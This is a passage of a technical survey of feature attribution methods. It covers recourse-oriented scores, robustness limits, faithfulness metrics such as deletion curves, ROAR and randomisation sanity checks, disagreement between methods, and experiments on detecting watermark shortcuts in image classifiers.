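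Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better decision from a model. It is one of the main reasons people give for requiring explanations. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the "principal reasons" for refusing someone credit. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that lenders typically choose these reasons by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores.

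The result can be what Cheon and colleagues call reasons without recourse. In one of their examples, a lender uses two yes-or-no features: whether an applicant is at least 60 years old and whether they have at least $60,000 in savings. The most accurate model for the lender's data approves only applicants under 60 with high savings. These applicants make up a quarter of the data, so the model's average output is 0.25.

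The model refuses a 65-year-old applicant with low savings. Either feature alone is enough for a refusal, so the Shapley value with marginal removal gives each −0.125. A letter based on these scores would list age and low savings as equal reasons. But the model would still refuse the applicant if they saved more, and they can't become younger. The scores correctly divide the gap between this refusal and the average decision, but the applicant can't use them to get approved.

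Cheon and colleagues propose a score that measures recourse directly. A feature's responsiveness is the share of the possible changes to that feature alone that would lead to approval. To compute it, one lists the values the person could reach and queries the model on each. The list takes account of facts such as that age can't fall, or that a longer account history also makes the applicant older. In another of their examples, a 24-year-old has three loans and no guarantor. The model's decisions are:

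| Loans | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | Refused (the actual case) |
| 2 | No | Approved |
| 1 | No | Refused |
| 0 | No | Approved |
| 0 to 3 | Yes | Approved |

Two of the three possible reductions in loans lead to approval, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1, and age scores 0. If the model ignores age and all combinations of the other two features are equally likely, the Shapley values for the loans and the guarantor are both −0.375, so they don't show that finding a guarantor is more reliable than reducing the number of loans.

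Cheon and colleagues also give a real example in which a model trained on credit data refuses an applicant. The four features with the largest SHAP scores include age and credit utilisation, and no change to any of the four would lead to approval. The only features that could help on their own are monthly income and whether the applicant has multiple credit lines, and any possible change to the second would be enough for approval.

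The responsiveness score also has limits. The applicant with three loans would be refused after paying off two but approved after paying off only one, so people need to know the target value as well as the feature. The score counts all reachable values equally, though finding a guarantor may be much harder than repaying a loan. If every feature scores 0, the applicant may have no recourse or may need to change two features together, and the lender has to run further queries to find out which.

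Still, the approach supports another reply to the impossibility theorem, which is to design a score for the task at hand. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about its method, which trains a ranking of a language model's internal components on a goal that the user chooses.

### Helpful advice that jumps

People generally want scores designed for recourse to give similar applicants similar advice, so a small change in the input shouldn't change the scores sharply. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this requirement can conflict with giving useful advice.

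An attribution's scores can be treated as advice about the direction in which to change the input. An attribution is recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a sufficiently helpful change whenever the person has one within reach. It is robust if the scores vary continuously with the input. Under mild assumptions about what counts as helpful, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. The theorem doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it also covers methods designed to provide recourse.

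The model x² is enough to show why. Suppose a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction:

1. Moving right by 2 changes the output by 4x + 4, which is at least 1 if x is −0.75 or more.
2. Moving left by 2 changes it by 4 − 4x, which is at least 1 if x is 0.75 or less.
3. To the left of −0.75, only a move to the left helps, so the score must be negative. To the right of 0.75, it must be positive.
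4. A continuous score has to pass through 0 somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But everyone in that range has a helpful change available, so a score of 0 fails them.

The gradient, 2x, points in a direction that raises the output everywhere except at 0. No continuous score can do better, and failure at a single point may seem harmless. Integrated Gradients with a reference of 0 does much worse. Its score is x², which is positive on both sides of 0, so at x = −2 it points right, where every change within reach lowers the output. The theorem does not make this failure unavoidable.

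Unavoidable failures can still affect real users. Fokkema and colleagues describe a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person contrasts enough with the background. Their model measures contrast as the squared difference between the average brightness of each. If the averages are equal, the website rejects the picture. The user could fix it by darkening or lightening the background, but the slope of the model's output is 0 for every pixel. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients also gave blank maps, and LIME and SHAP gave flat ones that were no more helpful. The example came from one researcher's frustrated attempts to get a transport card for the Dutch railways, though he never learned why his picture failed.

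Fokkema and colleagues conclude that for recourse, helpful advice should take priority over smoothness. In the x² example, this means telling someone at −0.01 to go left and someone at 0.01 to go right. The advice changes abruptly between these two points, but it works for both people. A better solution may be to give each person a list of all the directions that would help, since the two lists would be the same.

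For some models, helpfulness and robustness do not conflict. Suppose the acceptable inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. Then every refused applicant has exactly one nearest acceptable input, which moves smoothly as the applicant's features change. An attribution that points towards this input is both helpful and robust, provided the input is within reach. Linear classifiers meet the convexity condition, but adding even one squared term can break it.

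### Dividing credit without predicting

Defenders of Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also reply that these scores were never meant to predict anything. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* notes that Sundararajan and colleagues describe attribution as assigning blame or credit for an output to the input features. Sarpong and Commey define it similarly. On this view, the score of +1 for 4x − 3x² is right, because x is responsible for the whole difference between the output, 1, and the reference output, 0.

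This is a good defence of the methods, but accepting it means giving up many of their uses. Bilodeau and colleagues quote the claim by Sundararajan and colleagues that Integrated Gradients can be used for "accounting the contributions of each feature". They object to then inferring from a contribution near zero that the model doesn't use the feature near the input being explained. That inference is invalid for ReLU networks. Advising a loan applicant, or concluding that a classifier ignores a watermark, requires evidence about how the relevant changes affect the model's output.

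An attribution score predicts the effect of changing a feature when the reference differs from the input only in that feature. Suppose a lender recorded an applicant's income incorrectly, and the applicant wants to know whether the error affected the model's output. If the reference is the corrected record, only income differs. Integrated Gradients and single-reference Shapley values with marginal removal then give every other feature a score of 0, and by completeness the score for income is exactly the effect of the error. The lender could get the same number by running the model once on the corrected record and subtracting the result from the original output.

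## How is the faithfulness of an attribution tested?

The lender in the last example could check the score for income by running the model once more. Researchers test attribution methods in much the same way, by altering inputs and comparing the change in output with the change they expected from the scores. They hope to measure faithfulness, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines as how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model reached its prediction. Plausibility, by contrast, is how convincing the explanation is to people.

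An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with sensible reasons for it. If the model relied on something else, the judge may accept a prediction that the real reasons would have discredited. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here.

Some researchers advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because people who could tell how a model reasons wouldn't need an explanation. They also advise against comparing attribution scores with the words that annotators marked as important. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model on a multiple-choice reading test and then blanked out the questions. The model kept its answer 64% of the time. A faithful explanation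 of those answers might give the question almost no weight, and an annotator would mark that explanation wrong.

An explanation may help people and still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

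*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) proposes a metric whose rankings match people's preferences better than earlier metrics do, and concludes that faithfulness and plausibility can go together. They do, for example, when a network recognises dogs by their heads and the map highlights the head. But people would prefer that map even if the network had used the grass, so agreement with their preferences is weak evidence that a metric measures faithfulness.

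Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it loses information, and a critic can always find an input where the lost information matters. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. By this standard, experiments on trained networks matter more than worst-case theorems.

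### Deletion curves and related tests

The deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the features by their scores.
2. Replace the top feature with some fill, such as zero, and record the model's output.
3. Replace the next feature as well, and continue until none are left.
4. Average the recorded outputs, which gives roughly the area under the curve.

A low average is good, because the output should fall quickly if the top features matter most. For images, researchers usually delete a few percent of the pixels at a time.

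Suppose a model adds up four features, and the input is (6, 5, 4, 3), so the output is 18. Method A compares the input with zeros and gives the scores (6, 5, 4, 3). Method B compares it with the average values in the training data, (6, 4, 2, 0), and gives (0, 1, 2, 3). Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value would all produce these scores with those references. With zero as the fill, the deletion curves are:

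| Features deleted | Output, method A's order | Output, method B's order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 1 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 10 |

Method A does better on this test. The insertion test instead starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a higher average is better.

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes two measures that researchers often use for text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the top-ranked words are removed, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain, and it should be small. These measures resemble the necessity and sufficiency of a single feature, but they apply to a group of words that the attribution method chose.

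These tests use only the order of the scores. Ancona and colleagues' Sensitivity-N test also uses their sizes. It takes many random groups of N features and calculates the correlation between the sum of each group's scores and the change in output when the group is removed.

### The fill decides the winner

Every one of these tests has to put something in place of the removed features. Here are the results for the two methods with each fill, using the top two features for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and groups of two for the correlation:

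| Test | Fill of zero: A, B | Fill of averages: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 8, 10 | 16, 14 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 10, 8 | 14, 16 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 11, 7 | 1, 5 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 7, 11 | 5, 1 |
| Correlation (higher is better) | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |

Changing the fill reverses every result, even though the model, the input and the scores stay the same. Method A correctly predicts what happens when features are set to zero, and method B correctly predicts what happens when they are set to their average, so each test favors the method based on the same fill as the test.

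Ju and colleagues make this objection in general terms. A test that deletes a single word and records the fall in output computes that word's score under leave-one-out, the text version of occlusion. Researchers who use the test to evaluate another attribution method are therefore measuring its similarity to leave-one-out and calling that faithfulness.

They demonstrated the problem with a classifier of film reviews and three methods. Leave-one-out deletes a word. Marg replaces it with words that a language model considers likely in its place. HEDGE keeps a span of words and covers the rest with padding tokens. The table gives the area under the curve for three tests:

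| Method | Delete top words (lower is better) | Replace top words with likely ones (lower is better) | Pad unimportant words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.526 | 0.666 | 0.896 |
| Marg | 0.588 | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| HEDGE | 0.638 | 0.702 | 0.984 |

Each method scores best on the test that most resembles it. HEDGE came last both when the researchers deleted important words and when they replaced them, and it came first only when they altered the unimportant words instead. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) likewise warns that researchers can manipulate faithfulness metrics.

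The tests can still be useful despite this objection. A deletion curve removes features together, and, as with model A, scores for single removals may not predict the result. A method that does well on the curve therefore gives information about joint removals with that particular fill. This is useful to someone who cares about those removals, provided the fill doesn't produce inputs that are strange to the model. *AttributionLab* (2023) found that when the fill did produce such inputs, rankings from these tests matched known correct ones much less well.

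Deletion and insertion tests can also contradict each other. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared 11 established methods on ImageNet photographs. On ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients had the best deletion score, 0.065, and the worst insertion score, 0.154, probably because it tends to give scattered pixels high scores. Blacking out scattered pixels soon disrupts the network, but the same pixels alone on a black background show very little of the object. A paper that reported only one of the two tests could therefore present Integrated Gradients as either the best or the worst of the 11 methods.

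### Deleting pixels and retraining

When deleting pixels lowers a network's accuracy, the network may have lost useful information or may be reacting to the fill. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They ranked the pixels of every training and test image and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the mean colour. For each combination of method and percentage, they trained five ResNet-50s from scratch on the altered images. If a ranking is good, those images should contain little for the new networks to learn from.

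An experiment on ImageNet showed how much retraining matters. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network was right 0.5% of the time. A network trained on such images was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 76.7% on complete images. Most of the original network's drop in accuracy therefore came from the images being unlike those it was trained on, not from lost information.

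They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were a good one, but with retraining it didn't fall until the 12 uninformative features had been removed.

On ImageNet, the retrained networks had these accuracies, in percent, where lower is better for the method:

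| Pixels ranked by | 10% replaced | 50% replaced | 90% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 72.7 | 69.1 | 63.5 |
| Edge filter that ignores the network | 72.9 | 71.6 | 65.9 |
| Gradient | 72.9 | 71.0 | 66.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 72.0 | 68.2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 72.3 | 71.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 69.4 | 41.6 | 11.1 |

Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods did worse than a random ranking at every level of replacement on all three of their datasets, but their figures show Guided Backpropagation slightly ahead of random with 10% of pixels replaced. Ordinary SmoothGrad also did worse than random, and sometimes worse than the single gradients it averages. On photographs of birds, replacing the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest left accuracy at 65.0%, compared with 66.7% on complete images.

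Part of this failure comes from how the signed scores were ranked. Large positive scores came first and large negative scores last, so the pixels left in the image included those with the most negative scores, which may be just as informative. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the basic methods, so that only size affected the ranking, all three did slightly better than random. Squaring doesn't explain why averaging squared gradients over noisy copies did so much better still, and the researchers left that question open.

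Later work suggests that a high ROAR score may not reflect faithfulness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, processed finished maps without using the network or the data. Such processing can't add information about the network, but it often improved the ROAR score. They trace this to a bias towards blurry maps. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a new network can often recover scattered missing pixels, but a blurry map leads to the removal of whole regions, which are harder to recover. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing its own maps raised their ROAR performance to the level of the best methods.

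The order of deletion can also change how attribution methods rank. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) reports a test in which the model is retrained after deleted pixels are replaced with a fixed value. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked best of the methods shown when the least important pixels were deleted first, and worst when the most important were deleted first.

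A more basic objection to ROAR is that it never tests the network whose predictions the scores explain. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR shows how well a method identifies the key features of the dataset. When a feature is deleted, a retrained model can use its copy instead. So for the model that returns x1 in the copied-feature data, the correct ranking looks as bad as one that puts an irrelevant feature first.

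Hooker and colleagues anticipate this, and argue that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and that redundancy shows up as a sudden fall once all the copies are deleted. But in the copied-feature example, that fall comes when x2 is deleted, even though the original model never used x2. They accept that ROAR can go wrong for models that ignore some of their inputs, but argue that deep networks don't do this. A large network can still depend much more on one of two redundant features than on the other, and ROAR can't show which.

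### Comparing texts of different lengths

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* criticises comprehensiveness and sufficiency for removing words entirely, which is a crude way to test scores that vary continuously. It cites Jacovi and Goldberg's call for degrees of faithfulness, although they meant degrees across tasks and inputs, not the partial removal of words. "Soft" versions of the two measures treat each score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept in the sufficiency test, which measures how well the model's original prediction is preserved, and an 80% chance of being removed in the comprehensiveness test.

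Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in these measures. A method with higher scores on average keeps more of the text, so its sufficiency improves even if it chooses words badly. On film reviews with a Llama model, the original measure gave:

| Scores from | Words kept, on average | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
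|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 80 | 0.132 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 21 | 0.087 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

Random numbers won because they kept about four times as many words.

The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of the text. For example, with scores of (0.81, 0.25, 0.09, 0.01), an average of 29% of a four-word text is kept. Setting α = 1/2 changes the scores to (0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1), which raises the average to 45% and preserves the words' order of importance. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and take the area under the resulting curve.

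After the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models in their main comparison. The corrected comprehensiveness measure separates methods less well. Random scores beat three of the eight methods on one model, and on the other they came first on short film reviews. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. On one of them, its lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where the figures are several times larger than elsewhere. Three of the older methods beat it on the average of the other four datasets.

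The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't resolve the circularity objection, because the measures still remove a word by setting its embedding to zero. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting input may differ from any natural text.

### The right output by another route

A high insertion score is not enough to make a map faithful. Zhang and McMillan searched directly for the maps with the highest scores. For each photograph, they optimised a set of nested masks so that the network would favour the predicted class as strongly as possible with only part of the image showing. On ResNet-50, the resulting maps had an insertion score of 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best established method, but they were fragmented and noisy.

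To find out how the network reached its prediction on the masked images, Zhang and McMillan looked at its internal channels, each of which responds to a particular kind of pattern:

1. On the complete photograph, they switched off channels in a late layer, always choosing the one whose loss hurt the prediction most, until the class probability had fallen below half of its original value.
2. They repeated the insertion test with those channels switched off.
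3. They calculated the share of the insertion score that survived.

With the optimised maps, 82% of the score remained, compared with 38% to 46% for the other methods. On the masked images, the network reached the same class largely without the channels it had relied on for the photograph, an effect Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. On ResNet-50, the optimisation could even produce the requested class from an all-black image for 97% of the classes they tried.

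The optimised maps correctly identify pixels that are sufficient for the prediction when the rest of the image is replaced, as the insertion test requires. But they don't explain how the network recognised the original photograph, which is what most readers of a heatmap want to know.

Zhang and McMillan also made a restrained version, which blocks any optimisation step that would push a unit's activation further from its value on the photograph. Its insertion score on ResNet-50 was 0.590, still higher than that of the established methods, but only 42% of that score remained when the channels were masked. They caution that their measure can rank methods but can't certify that any of them is faithful, since every partly masked image changes the network's internal states to some extent. A version of the measure for a vision transformer, which masks patches instead of channels, did not distinguish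 the unrestrained maps from those of two established methods.

### When methods disagree

Methods can also perform equally well on the same test and give different explanations. Afifi (2026), in *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, studied neural networks that plan delivery routes for 50 customers one stop at a time. Disturbing the customer with the highest gradient score changed the network's next choice about half the time, and the average rates for Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT were within 0.02 of the gradient's. But the methods disagreed when Afifi grouped the scores by type of constraint. For one kind of network, the gradient assigned about 60% of the credit to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while Integrated Gradients assigned its largest share, over 40%, to delivery time windows.

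Afifi concludes that equally faithful attributions can give different explanations. The test is too coarse to show that both explanations are faithful, because it perturbs each customer as a whole, with demand, location and time window together. Two methods could pick the same customer for different reasons and get the same test result. To find out whether demand or time windows mattered more, one would have to change each separately.

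Disagreements like this are common in practice. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree about the top features, their order, or their signs. All but one thought the scores themselves weren't comparable across methods.

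Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods ranked the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 positions. On photographs, the scores from LIME and KernelSHAP, which were both computed for large regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90. The scores from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which were computed for single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

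The pattern of agreement suggests that much of this disagreement arises because the methods answer different questions. On records of criminal defendants, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. The first pair measures slopes, while the second measures contributions relative to a reference. The pairs disagreed even for logistic regression, whose logit is linear, so its slopes and the contributions to it are both exact. Similarly, in the forecast with two investments, one investment ranked first by slope and the other by contribution.

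Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more on complex models because each gets the true explanation wrong in its own way. Some disagreements are certainly errors caused by using too few integration steps or samples. But Krishna and colleagues increased these numbers until the scores settled, so such errors probably explain little of the disagreement they found.

Khakzar and colleagues ask whether conflicting explanations might all be correct. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. The question becomes well-posed once someone specifies what they want to know. If a user wants to know what happens when an income is set to zero, for example, one of two conflicting scores may be wrong. And if two methods use the same output, reference, way of removing features and way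 of averaging, any difference between their scores means that at least one was computed incorrectly.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that their explanations agree more. This could reduce confusion for users, but a slope and a contribution should differ when the features have different values, and even if they agreed, they would still answer different questions.

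In a separate survey by Krishna and colleagues, 14 people said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as choosing the method that was easiest to implement or most recently published, and five had no way to settle them. The other two proposed measuring faithfulness, which would still require them to choose a fill.

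## Do attributions reveal what a network has learned?

Randomisation tests don't require choosing a fill, because they alter the network instead of the input. A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so if scrambling them leaves a saliency map unchanged, the map can't show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

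### Scrambled weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the map with the original after each step. The second trains another network of the same design on images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise the labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on its training images, but it does no better than chance on new ones. If its maps look like those of a network trained on the correct labels, the maps don't depend on the relation between images and labels.

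The gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. The maps from the two failing methods hardly changed no matter how many layers the researchers scrambled, and they closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

The signs of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input scores changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the photograph was still recognizable from the absolute values. A linear model of four pixels shows why. If the image is (0, 0, 1, 1) and the trained weights are (3, −1, 2, 4), gradient times input gives (0, 0, 2, 4). With random weights of (−2, 1, −3, 2), it gives (0, 0, −3, 2). A heatmap of absolute values highlights the last two pixels both times, because a black pixel scores 0 whatever its weight.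 Those zeros are correct for both models if the reference is black, but a reader could easily take the second map for a sensible explanation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task as well as the method. In a standard set of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the picture, so a map may highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. They therefore designed tasks in which the right map should differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one. The method also passed when the task was to tell whether the bottom half of a digit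 was missing.

Yona and Greenfeld judged these maps by eye, from examples, but the examples are enough to refute the idea that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the weights. They don't conflict with the finding by Nie and colleagues about its maps for different classes, because that finding concerns a single network. They also don't change the original failure on ordinary photo classifiers.

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the tests to rank methods. The usual measure of change is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would get a nearly perfect result, since its maps would never resemble each other. Noisy methods such as the gradient therefore have an advantage unrelated to faithfulness.

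Their other objection is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no set of upper layers can make the output depend on it, so an accurate map gives the lake no importance before or after scrambling. Strong signals also tend to stay important. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit through random weights. When the stronger group's contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Some architectures also have connections that carry signals around the scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of such a network, its logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones, so its map should have stayed similar too.

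They also point out that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that replaces patches with blurred copies. This is weaker evidence, because blurring changes patches with many edges the most, so a map that resembles an edge detector's output could do well for that reason alone.

Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check. If a method fails, its maps can't be used to tell apart the two networks being compared on that task. Passing shows very little, because a method that reversed the sign of every gradient would pass as easily as the gradient itself.

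### The horse and the watermark

A more direct approach is to check whether a map reveals a particular thing that a network has learned. The best-known case is in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. The researchers compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local image patterns and feeds the summary to a linear model. Both were trained on a popular collection of photographs, and they recognised horses almost equally well, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%.

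LRP's map for the neural network highlighted the horse and rider, while its map for the other classifier highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a watermark, and apparently nobody had noticed in years of using the collection.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the watermark from the images. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. The maps had suggested what to edit, and the edits showed that the watermark changed the Fisher vector classifier's answers but had little effect on the neural network.

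The team also found a shortcut that they had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand. Their method, SpRAy, computes heatmaps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so that a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of pictures. For aeroplanes, they found that the neural network was using the padding that software had added to make the images square. The padding repeated the border pixels, which are mostly plain sky in aeroplane photographs. Changing it strongly affected the output. This is good evidence that attributions can help find an unknown shortcut, at least when experts analyse many of them together.

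*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) later reported a similar result for another type of model, a detector that treats horses as anomalies. The detector's heatmaps highlight the horse watermark as well as the bars and fences around the horses.

### Cats, dogs and a planted watermark

Clark and colleagues tested whether the heatmap would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not relied on it. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions of the data: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with it on half of each, and one without it. For each version they trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the photographs and five starting points for each split.

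The table shows how well the networks did on each kind of test data. Each figure is the percentage chance that a network correctly ranks a random photograph of one animal against a random photograph of the other.

| Watermark in training | Test: predicts class | Test: random | Test: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts class | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Random | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

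The first row shows that the networks did learn the shortcut, because they got much worse when the watermark stopped predicting the class.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to every test image, with and without the watermark. They ignored the signs of the scores and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image. A ratio of 2 therefore means that these pixels scored twice as high as a typical pixel. For cats with the watermark, the average ratios were:

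| Method | Predicts class in training | Random in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

Without the watermark, the same pixels had ratios close to 1. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the class in training or appeared at random explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter that ignores the network gave a ratio of 1.79, similar to many in the table, and its maps looked similar too.

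Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly show which structures stand out in an image and depend little on what the network learned. They suggest that the horse watermark may have been so visible in the heatmap partly because it was bright and had sharp edges.

Judging whether the maps were wrong also requires knowing how much the watermark affected each network's output. Clark and colleagues had every test image in both versions but don't report how much the output changed between them. Their accuracy figures give a partial answer. For networks that had never seen a watermark in training, accuracy fell from 89.8 to 87.1 when it appeared at random, and to 84.7 when it appeared mostly on dogs. So the watermark affected their outputs, and probably made them lean towards "cat". A network can respond strongly to something it never trained on, and a high attribution score may correctly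 reflect that response.

The results for the networks trained with random watermarks are harder to dismiss. These networks' accuracy was almost the same on every test set, so the watermark as a whole probably had little effect on their outputs. Yet four of the five methods gave its pixels scores about 1.7 times the average.

Part of the reason may be that the ratio ignores signs. Suppose a watermark makes two pixels brighter by 1 each. In one network the slopes for these pixels are 2 and 2, so the watermark raises the output by 4. In another they are 2 and −2, so the watermark doesn't change the output. With the unmarked photograph as the reference, Integrated Gradients gives scores of (2, 2) and (2, −2), which correctly sum to 4 and 0. Without signs, the average score is 2 for both networks. A network that used the watermark as a suppressor variable, subtracting it from the fur behind it,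 could therefore look the same by this ratio as one that relied on the watermark as a shortcut.

Attribution scores also depend on the reference. In a further experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same, but with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule the watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it. Both methods compare the image with zeros, so reversing the code changed the reference from black to white. A bright watermark differs a lot from black but only a little from white, so the scores measured a different contrast each time. Clark and colleagues instead take the result as a sign that these methods respond mostly to the raw pixel values.

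The same applies to their second study, on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. The shortcut was the brightness of the whole image, and accuracy fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness stopped predicting the class. For every method except Deconvolution, brighter images had higher scores for lightness regardless of the training data. Some increase is expected with a reference of zero lightness, because brighter images are further from it.

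The resemblance to an edge filter is also ambiguous, because a network that recognised animals by their outlines would have an accurate map full of edges. But the maps don't follow the networks' behaviour closely. The networks that had learned the shortcut lost the most accuracy when the watermark became random, yet the watermark scored lower in their maps than in those of networks that had never seen it. A reader therefore can't tell a shortcut from a harmless mark using an unsigned heatmap made with default settings. Supporting the wider claim that the network hardly affects the map would require comparing the change in each map with the change in the corresponding output.

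### Cues that a network ignores

An earlier experiment, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), did check the output. The researchers planted three cues (a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They then added each cue to images that a network had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the prediction changed to the class that went with the cue. They classed a network as relying on a cue if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

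They then compared the maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The figures are SSIM values, where higher means a closer match. A useful method should give high values for networks that rely on the tag and low values for normal networks.

| Method | Hand X-rays: relies on tag | Hand X-rays: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
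| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
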